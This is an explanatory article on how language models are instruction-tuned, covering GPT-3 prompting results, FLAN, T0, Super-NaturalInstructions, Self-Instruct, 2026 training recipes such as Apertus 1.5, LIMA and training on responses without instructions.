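# Instruction Tuning and Preference Training: How Language Models Learned to Take Instructions, and Why Preferred Answers Are Not Always Reliable Ones

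## Language models, prompts and distributions

Instruction tuning and preference training are two stages in making an AI assistant. Both start from a language model, a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Instruction tuning trains that model further on many tasks, each described in ordinary words, so that a user can ask for a new task by describing it. Preference training then adjusts the model toward the answers that judges, human or artificial, pick over the alternatives. It is harder to tell whether answers that judges liked on one set of prompts are a sign of good answers elsewhere, and that question depends on some ideas older than either method.

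### A model that continues text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to x_T, a model with parameters θ (its adjustable numbers) gives the whole text a probability by multiplying one prediction after another:

$$p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x_1)\, p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{T-1})$$

Training adjusts θ to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has had only this training. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most from filtered web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

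The text a user gives the model is the prompt, and a base model treats it as the beginning of a document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story requests instead of a story, including one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily appear in a list of writing exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. In a second example, the prompt showed a short program and asked what the list C in it was for, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, much as an exam paper would.

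Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make the contrast vivid but did not select among the outputs, so the examples illustrate the behaviour without showing how common it was. Their diagnosis, which does not depend on the examples, is that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following "the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving people what they asked for only where the training text happens to contain requests followed by good answers.

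### Telling a model which task to do

For years, researchers usually avoided the problem by fine-tuning a trained model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for one particular job. A model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative needs no instruction, because it never does anything else. But every task required a new dataset, which Brown and colleagues put at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They also worried that a big model fine-tuned on a small, uniform dataset can score well by fitting accidental patterns in it.

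One solution was to put a description of the task into the input. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (decaNLP), trained a single network on ten tasks by recasting each as a question about a passage. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" For film reviews, it included the words "Is this review negative or positive?", as quoted in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022). When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", performance fell only a little. The network needed only to copy one of the two labels from the question, which it had learned to do for reviews.

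Sharing one network also made translation worse. The jointly trained version with the best total score reached 13.7 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations, out of 100) on translation, while the same design trained on translation alone reached 25.5. But joint training improved the extraction of kinds of facts that the training data had not covered, raising the score from 15.6 to 34.7.

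Google's T5 replaced the question with a short prefix. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave it the input "translate English to German: That is good." and trained it to output "Das ist gut." Every task took this form of text in, text out, even those whose answer was a single label. (T5 is not a base model in the sense used here: its first round of training was to fill in missing stretches of text, where GPT-3's was to predict the next token.)

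A prefix of this kind is barely an instruction. Raffel and colleagues found that its exact wording had limited impact, as one would expect if the model learned each task from the labelled examples and used the prefix only to identify which set of examples applied. They did not explore the wording much further, and their basic recipe still fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task.

Brown and colleagues used GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They put everything about the task into the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt holds an instruction and no worked examples. In the one-shot setting it holds one example, and in the few-shot setting it holds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A few-shot prompt for translation might list English sentences with their French versions and end on an untranslated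 English sentence. This suits a base model well because the probable continuation is another translation, so the model can do the task without treating the prompt as a request. Raffel and colleagues describe an older trick that works the same way, in which the user puts "TL;DR:" after a long document because a likely continuation is a summary.

### Why examples did more than instructions

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in all three settings on a wide range of tasks. The scores date from 2020 and don't show what current models can do, but their pattern is informative. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

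| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Translating Romanian into English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

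A single worked example cannot teach a model Romanian and can hardly teach it addition, so GPT-3 must have had most of the ability already. The example indicated what sort of output should come next. Brown and colleagues left open whether, for tasks in general, the model learns something new from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. For translation, recognition seems much more likely.

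LAMBADA illustrates the process. The right completion is always one word, but nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that, so a base model also gives probability to longer continuations that would be good prose. The model can infer the rule from a series of fill-in-the-blank examples. One example was evidently too few, as accuracy dropped below the zero-shot figure. (The zero-shot test used a different layout, so the number of examples is not the only thing that changed.) Scores in the bottom two rows hardly change, which is consistent with this explanation because both tests already consist of text to be completed, so examples had little to add. Brown and colleagues found some of the Winograd items in GPT-3's training data, though they judged the effect small.

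Natural language inference is a harder case. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the instruction-tuned model FLAN, names it among the tasks where GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot. The paper suggests, as "one potential reason", that without examples a model struggles with prompts unlike the format of its training text. That is plausible, because people rarely write down two sentences and then ask whether the first implies the second.

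But the numbers only partly support this. On the third round of ANLI, an inference test designed to be difficult, guessing scores 33.3%, and GPT-3 went from 34.5% zero-shot to 40.2% few-shot. On the second round it went from 35.4% to 34.0%. If the unfamiliar format were the only problem, examples should have helped on both. GPT-3 also couldn't lose points by producing unrelated text, because on tests with a fixed set of answers the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of having it write one. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences. On a related test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% few-shot, no better than guessing, and none of the several phrasings they tried worked well. So the zero-shot gap in inference probably reflects both an unfamiliar format and a real lack of skill, and the scores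 do not show how much each contributed.

### Distributions, and what an average constrains

Saying that a prompt is unlike the format of a model's training text is a loose way to talk about a distribution, which is the set of cases that can come up, together with how often each one does. Suppose someone learns to drive in a flat town over one summer. Her lessons are mostly on quiet streets in dry weather, with some main roads, an occasional cloudburst and never any ice. If the examiner chooses a route in the same town that she has not driven before, he is testing her on held-out data, which means new cases from the same distribution. Passing shows that she has done more than memorize a few routes. If she drives on mountain roads in January, the mix of cases differs from the one she trained on. This is called distribution shift, and her pass in July is weak evidence of how well she will drive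 there.

Language tests can use the same kinds of text as the training data or different kinds. In the inference dataset that McCann and colleagues used, the training examples came from sources such as transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports, and the test pairs came partly from those genres and partly from new ones. They also tried their network on a separate collection of inference questions, where it scored 62% with no further training and 87% after fine-tuning on that collection. The task was nominally the same, so the 25-point difference gives some idea of how much the change in data lowered the score.

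It is not always clear whether test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. This is stricter than setting aside prompts at random, because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other, but both groups of customers used the same OpenAI service.

Distributions matter for training because a training objective is an average over one. Write D for the training distribution and ℓ(θ, x) for the loss, a number that says how badly the model with parameters θ does on case x. Training looks for parameters that make this small:

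$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(\theta, x)\,]$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss over x drawn from D. For a base model, ℓ(θ, x) is −log p_θ(x), which is large when the model assigns the real text a low probability. When the possible cases can be listed, the expectation is the sum of each case's loss multiplied by its probability under D. In practice nobody can compute the expectation over all of D, so researchers train on a finite sample and use held-out data to check that the result holds beyond it.

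A case with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so the learner's average over the summer is the same whether or not she could control a skid. If the loss rises by 1 on a case that turns up once in a thousand, L rises by only 0.001. The objective therefore directly constrains behavior only on the cases D contains, and roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

A model can still do well outside D. It uses the same parameters for every case, so what it learns from one carries over to others, often very well, just as gentle braking learned in the rain may help on ice. But this is a by-product of training, because the sum includes no terms for cases outside D.

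People also choose D. By size, Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the text collected for GPT-3, but Brown and colleagues considered it high quality and gave it 3% of the training mix. Training therefore went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. About 93% of the words in the training data were English, which was also a result of people's choices.

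### Ability, recognition and dependability

When a language model gives a bad answer, it may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to but the prompt doesn't elicit the task the user had in mind. It may also be that the ability and the prompt are both adequate on some attempts but not on others. People tend to describe all three cases as "the model can't do it", but they call for different remedies.

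GPT-3's mistakes on sums were mostly due to the prompt. With one example in the prompt, it got 99.6% of two-digit additions right, so a lack of arithmetic ability can hardly explain the 23% it missed without an example. Likewise, the frog story is no evidence that GPT-3 could not write fiction in French. Ouyang and colleagues similarly caution that some of their other samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it into a "question answering" mode. The test of word meanings looks more like missing ability, although failing to find a prompt that works never quite proves that none exists.

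A single output can't show how dependably a model answers a prompt. GPT-3 replied to the question about the program with multiple-choice options, but that was one of many possible outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues note that it did answer the question about 50% of the time. Someone who tried the prompt only once would have come away sure either that GPT-3 could explain code or that it couldn't.

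## How instruction tuning is done

GPT-3 was often capable of a task even when it failed to do it from a description. In 2021 several research groups tried to fix this with instruction tuning. Researchers collect tasks, write instructions for them, put every example into a common text format and continue training a language model on the result. Then they test the model on types of task that they left out of the training.

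### Turning a labelled example into instructions

Writing a large set of tasks from scratch takes a lot of resources, so the early collections mostly reused existing datasets. In *Introducing FLAN*, Bosma and Wei (2021) give this as their reason for using templates. A template is an instruction with gaps that a program fills with the parts of an example.

A dataset for natural language inference stores each example as a premise, a hypothesis and a label. Suppose the premise is "Maria sold her red bicycle to a neighbour on Friday", the hypothesis is "Maria's neighbour bought a bicycle", and the label is "entailment", which means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Three templates turn this one example into three training pairs:

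| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| If "Maria sold her red bicycle to a neighbour on Friday" is true, is it also true that "Maria's neighbour bought a bicycle"? | Yes |
| Maria sold her red bicycle to a neighbour on Friday. Can we conclude that Maria's neighbour bought a bicycle? Options: yes, no, impossible to say. | Yes |
| Maria sold her red bicycle to a neighbour on Friday. Write a sentence that must be true if this one is. | Maria's neighbour bought a bicycle. |

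The plain yes-or-no question follows a template for T0, a model that Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. The list of options comes from FLAN. Without the list, a model may split its probability among "yes", "certainly" and "that's right", making "yes" look less likely than it should. Asking for a new sentence reverses the task by making the hypothesis the answer.

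Templates take little work because someone writes each one once and a program applies it to the whole dataset. FLAN had 620 templates, ten for each of 62 datasets, which could be applied to up to 30,000 examples per dataset. The FLAN and T0 researchers also had to decide how often to draw from each dataset. T0's training datasets differed in size by a factor of about a hundred, so drawing examples at random would have devoted most of the training to a few big ones. Both groups therefore limited the weight of large datasets.

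### The loss, and which tokens count

Write x for the instruction, including any text it refers to, and y₁ to y_m for the tokens of the answer. The loss on one pair is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 after the question about the bicycle, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. When the answer is a whole sentence, the loss has a term for each token. Giving a high probability to a different sentence that would have been just as good, such as "Maria sold something on Friday", does not reduce the loss.

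Instruction tuning uses the base model's loss but leaves out the terms for the instruction tokens, which practitioners call masking. Because of the mask, the model is not trained to produce instructions, but the instruction remains in its input and the probability of every answer token still depends on it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The bicycle question has 23 words of instruction and a one-word answer, so without a mask most of the loss would come from predicting details such as what Maria sold and on which day. Masking also fits the purpose of instruction tuning, which is to teach the model to answer requests rather than write more of them, as GPT-3 did when asked for a frog story. These arguments are based on how the loss works, not on experimental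 results.

Some models need no mask. T0 is built on T5, which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, so it never trains on generating the instruction. Models like GPT-3 treat everything as one stream of text, so developers have to choose what to mask. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model that share a base and a data mix. The loss covers every assistant turn in a conversation for the version that answers directly, but only the final turn and its reasoning for the version that reasons first. For the reasoning version, the developers move this target along the conversation to get up to five training samples from it.

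Masking also means that a dataset's size is better judged by the tokens that count toward the loss, since a mixture that looks broad by number of examples can be much narrower by that measure. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion counted toward the loss after masking. Mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the tokens that counted, because their answers are long.

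### Chat templates

Early instruction tuning used single instructions, but an assistant needs to handle conversations with text from several parties. A chat template converts a conversation into one string by putting special tokens around each message. One pair of tokens encloses the system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), and other pairs enclose the user's question and the assistant's answer.

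When someone uses the model, software builds this string up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model is still continuing a document, as GPT-3 did, but the document now has a fixed layout, and in training a helpful answer always followed that marker.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model, includes the end-of-turn marker in the loss along with the assistant's replies, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. Base models are bad at stopping. When researchers gave GPT-3 only task definitions, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

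*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the template for the Swiss family of open models of that name. The template has a separate developer message that lists the tools the model may call. If a conversation has no system message, the template inserts an empty one so that text from a user can never occupy that slot. Dedicated markers enclose each tool result, such as the temperature in Bern, and training leaves the result out of the loss. The model therefore learns to use results without learning to make them up. The previous version enclosed results in ordinary brackets, but the developers could not mask them reliably because brackets merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens.

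Such details cause trouble. For example, the markers around Apertus's private reasoning had two written forms, and the training data, reinforcement-learning code and serving software repeatedly used different ones.

### FLAN and its tests on unseen tasks

FLAN is the clearest example of the procedure because Wei and colleagues designed it to test whether instruction tuning helps with new kinds of task. They fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. That is about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the model's original training data.

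"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or natural language inference. The model tested on inference was trained without any inference datasets. It was also trained without the paraphrase datasets, since judging whether two sentences mean the same is close to judging whether one implies the other. Leaving out a whole cluster is a stricter test than leaving out one dataset while training on others of the same type. Each cluster under test required its own training run, so "FLAN", the name given to the model, refers to a set of models.

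Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. On ten datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. In translation, it beat zero-shot GPT-3 in all six comparisons but mostly lost to GPT-3 with examples.

The figure of 20 uses, for each dataset, the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. This slightly favours FLAN, because a user with a new task would have no such set. But GPT-3's published scores probably also benefited from well-chosen wording. Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of the inference test RTE on GPT-3. The published wording scored 58.8%, while the other nine scored close to chance, with a median of about 53%. FLAN's advantage over GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to come just from the choice of template.

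GPT-3 also had different training data from LaMDA-PT, so comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is more informative. According to Bosma and Wei, FLAN outperformed zero-shot prompting of the untuned model on all but four of the 25 tasks. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference. If both counts refer to the same comparison, the other four tests are the four exceptions. Wei and colleagues explain that many of these tests involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does, so an instruction to do it adds little.

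Sanh and colleagues found that an instruction can even lower a model's score. When they removed the instruction from their prompts for HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. Removing it made no substantial difference on Winogrande, a test of pronouns.

Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. In one, they kept three clusters for testing and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average performance on the test clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. They added the clusters in a fixed order, largest first, so the results don't show which cluster helped most.

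Another ablation tested whether training on many tasks would work just as well without instructions. The researchers trained one model on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. They trained another with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on the held-out clusters. The first result is hard to interpret because the model was tested with a kind of instruction absent from its training. The second is better evidence because that model did worse than FLAN even when it was tested with names instead of instructions.

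In the most surprising ablation, Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models on held-out tasks but made the other three worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

### More tasks, and a revised view of small models

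T0 appeared within weeks of FLAN. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, assembled a far larger public collection and used it to train a model called Tk-Instruct. Google also expanded FLAN that year into a collection called Flan 2022, which Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) analyse in *The Flan Collection*.

| | FLAN | T0 | Super-NaturalInstructions | Flan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
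| Material | 62 datasets | 62 datasets | 1,616 tasks | 1,836 tasks |
| Instructions | Ten short templates per dataset | About eight prompts per training dataset, from a pool written by 36 contributors | Definitions averaging 57 words, plus examples, from 88 contributors | Templates from earlier collections and hundreds of new ones |
| Largest tuned model | 137 billion parameters | 11 billion | 13 billion | 540 billion |
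| Left out for testing | One cluster at a time | Four types of task | 12 categories of task | Two outside benchmarks |

The task counts are not strictly comparable, because each group defined a task differently. Flan 2022 also includes most of the other collections.

T0's results contradicted FLAN's on small models. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at a sixteenth of the size, and a version with 3 billion parameters also gained from the tuning. Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons, but did not test which one mattered. The first is that T5, the model they tuned, had been trained to fill in missing text, which often works better than next-token prediction as preparation for fine-tuning. The second is that their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. One prompt, for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, is written from the viewpoint of a Quora administrator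 who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

They did find that varied prompts helped their own model. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made performance less sensitive to wording on 7. Wei and colleagues had found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN, possibly because FLAN's templates were more alike.

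Flan 2022 makes the capacity explanation look even weaker. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy kept rising with the number of tasks for every size except the smallest. If small models had run out of capacity after 40 tasks, adding hundreds more should have lowered their accuracy. Capacity does seem to have limited performance on the tasks in the training set, since that performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, more so in smaller models.

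All these favourable results come from T5, so they don't show how FLAN's own 8-billion-parameter model would have done with better data, but they do show that FLAN's result was not a general rule about size. Developers now routinely tune much smaller models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction tuning a 0.3-billion-parameter model, meant to run on personal devices, on about 3.16 million samples. This shows that developers consider tuning such small models worthwhile, but it doesn't test how the model handles unseen types of task, because its training mix was built to cover the abilities it needs.

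Wang, Mishra and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Performance on new tasks rose steadily each time they multiplied the number of training tasks, up to the full 757 in English, but stopped improving after 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. T5-large with 757 tasks scored 48.0 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with reference answers, out of 100), while the 3-billion-parameter T5 with 128 tasks scored 48.4. For a fixed budget, these results favour adding more tasks over adding more examples per task.

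Their main comparison also shows how much the format of an instruction matters. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on 119 unseen English tasks, while OpenAI's InstructGPT, which is sixteen times larger, scored 52.1. T0 scored 32.3, barely above the untuned T5's 30.2. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that T0 did badly because its training prompts were written very differently from their own long definitions. If so, Tk-Instruct had an advantage, because its training and test tasks shared a layout.

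Flan 2022 addressed this by mixing formats. Some training prompts contained only an instruction, some added worked examples, and some asked for reasoning before the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the mixture generally improved both few-shot and zero-shot performance. Removing the prompts with examples lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's few-shot score on MMLU from 52.4 to 38.7 and its zero-shot score from 50.3 to 47.3, although the zero-shot score rose slightly on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. Removing the templates that reverse tasks had a larger effect on the zero-shot MMLU score, which fell to 41.7.

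### Where instructions come from

Templates can only cover tasks that already have a dataset. These tend to be tasks that language researchers study, such as sorting reviews or answering questions about a passage, rather than everyday requests such as writing an awkward email to a landlord. Asking people for new tasks widens the range. Contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions invented some tasks and adapted others from the instructions given to crowdworkers. But this is slow, because each submission typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days.

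Prompts can also come from real users. OpenAI trained early versions of InstructGPT on requests from its customers, with answers written by people. That data is private, but open projects can use WildChat, a public collection of prompts from people talking to chatbots. The Allen Institute for AI included WildChat prompts in the instruction data for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), and replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Prompts from users can therefore come with answers written by a model. The full dataset has about 2.15 million samples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which used it to train another model.

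A model can write the instructions too. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi et al. (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their colleagues had written. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written in earlier rounds, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction.

When GPT-3 wrote the inputs for a classification task before the labels, it tended to write inputs that fit the same label. For a task of detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

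A filter removed instructions too similar to existing ones, requests involving images, and obviously broken examples. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%.

Training on this flawed material still helped a great deal. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after on the 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, when given only the task definitions. This was close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT. GPT-3 scored 37.9 when trained instead on a sample of T0's data, which had taken far more human work to produce.

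Despite the starting score of 6.8, most of the ability was evidently present before the tuning. In the original test, the untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 on the same tasks when each prompt included two worked examples as well as the definition. Some of the gain also came from learning when to stop, since the researchers set no stopping rule for GPT-3. This may be why wrong answers did so little damage. Wang, Kordi and colleagues note that most faulty examples were at least in the right format or partly correct.

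In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was trained on its own output. Taking answers from a stronger model instead soon became common. Alpaca, a well-known early case, paired generated instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web documents as the answers. They had a model write an instruction that each document could be answering, then trained on the pairs that the model rated best. This avoids invented answers, but the instructions can cover only the kinds of thing that people have already put on the web.

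### An open recipe from 2026

Apertus 1.5 combines nearly all of these sources. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS built it in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and released the training data and code along with the models. The text part of its instruction data contains 3,707,851 samples:

| Category | Share of text samples |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | 25.8% |
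| Mathematics and reasoning | 25.6% |
| Code and tool use | 19.8% |
| Regional, including Swiss German and Romansh | 15.4% |
| Medicine | 7.3% |
| General chat, safety and instructions with constraints | 6.1% |

Much of the work went into repairing data from elsewhere. In some answers in a multilingual dataset, the assistant called itself EuroLLM, the name of another model, so Xu and colleagues had other models rewrite those answers under the Apertus name. Some answers in a safety dataset refused harmless requests or complied with dangerous ones, so one model wrote replacements and another checked them.

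If training conversations list tools only when the assistant uses them, a model may learn to call a tool whenever one is available. To prevent this, the developers also added lists of tools to 131,557 conversations in which the assistant answers without using any.

They also had to decide which answers should include written-out reasoning. Training on reasoning raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points with reasoning switched on, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck repeating itself. They therefore trained a preliminary model and gave it eight attempts at each problem with a checkable answer. Problems it solved at least once stayed in the data without reasoning, and the rest received reasoning that led to a verified answer. Under this rule, 99% of the instruction-following prompts needed no reasoning,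 compared with 12% of the prompts in the largest mathematics set.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 159 billion tokens at this stage, most of them representing images. Text made up 7.8%, or around 12 billion tokens, which is still about fifty times FLAN's total.

Despite the dataset's size, only about 30,000 text samples, under 1%, have three or more turns. The training sequences were at most 16,384 tokens long, although the model can take in 262,144. After tuning, its score on RULER, a test of handling long inputs, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at the full length, while scores on short inputs held up. The training average did not show this drop because it included no long inputs. Xu and colleagues added another round of tuning with long examples to address the drop.

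Testing has changed as well. Wei and colleagues removed whole types of task from training, but a developer who wants a useful assistant has little reason to leave out a type such as mathematics. Xu and colleagues instead searched the training data for overlap with 595 benchmarks and removed the samples that matched. In one multilingual dataset, about 71% of the 9,114 flagged samples were translated test questions.

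This protects against memorised answers, but it is a narrower test than FLAN's. IFEval, for example, measures whether a model follows constraints that a program can check. Apertus's training data included constraints taken from IFEval and attached to other requests. After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 on the benchmark, having trained on the same kinds of constraint but not on the test prompts.

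## What instruction tuning teaches and how closely models follow instructions

GPT-3 became much better at following instructions after training on its own flawed output, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. If this is true of base models in general, instruction tuning mainly brings out what they can already do. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of the training data, such as most of the examples or all of the instructions, and seeing what the model still learned.

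### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, tuning should need only a small number of examples.

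The researchers tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The full dataset contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with FLAN's 246 million.

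Crowdworkers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer better or about as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4, whose answer they preferred in the other 57%. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. When the researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers more closely, they rated half excellent and found six that failed to do what the prompt asked.

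In one test, a user asked LIMA to order a large pizza from Domino's. LIMA replied "Sure", gave a placeholder instead of a web link, explained how to fill in the order, and added that it could not place the order without the user's credit card details. The training data contained no similar task, yet the reply reads like good customer service. LIMA could not have ordered a pizza even with those details, and training it on more sample answers would not have changed that.

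Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many of them did not improve it. These grades are reasonable evidence of how helpful the answers looked, but they do not measure how often the answers were correct.

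### Training without the instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on only the answers from the LIMA data, replacing each instruction with an empty string. For an instruction x and an answer y, ordinary instruction tuning reduces −log p(y | x), whereas this "response tuning" reduces −log p(y | empty string). Response tuning therefore shows the model what good answers look like without showing which instruction each one belongs to.

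An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary tuning on the same data, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the time, and the untuned models won less than 5%.

It seems odd that a model can match answers to requests after training that never paired them. Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that a base model can already do the matching but gives every assistant-like answer too little probability. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it might continue with a request for a cake recipe. An actual tiramisu recipe is less probable than that, but it may still be more probable than a good answer to some unrelated request. They tested this by checking how often the following held for pairs of instructions:

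$$p_\theta(\text{its own answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{the other instruction's answer} \mid \text{instruction})$$

It held for 80.4% of pairs in the untuned Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning therefore did not improve the matching, at least by this measure. (Long answers have low probability whatever the request, which may be why none of the figures is near 100%.)

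Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the models only needed to learn what an assistant's answers look like. They trained the models on one narrow task, whose answers would be bad responses to almost any other request.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
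| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on each narrow task except chess greatly improved responses to general requests. When the model trained on recipes explained how US states got their names, it began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, but then gave a fairly coherent answer. The maths model often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The chess model responded to nearly everything with a chess game, possibly because chess games begin with one of very few moves.

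The final experiment involved no training at all. The researchers multiplied the base model's probability for each next word w by one from a small set of handwritten rules:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

One rule makes stopping more likely as the answer gets longer, another penalises repeated words, and the last changes the probability of 15 particular words. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. None of the rules uses the request, so any connection between request and answer must have come from the base model.

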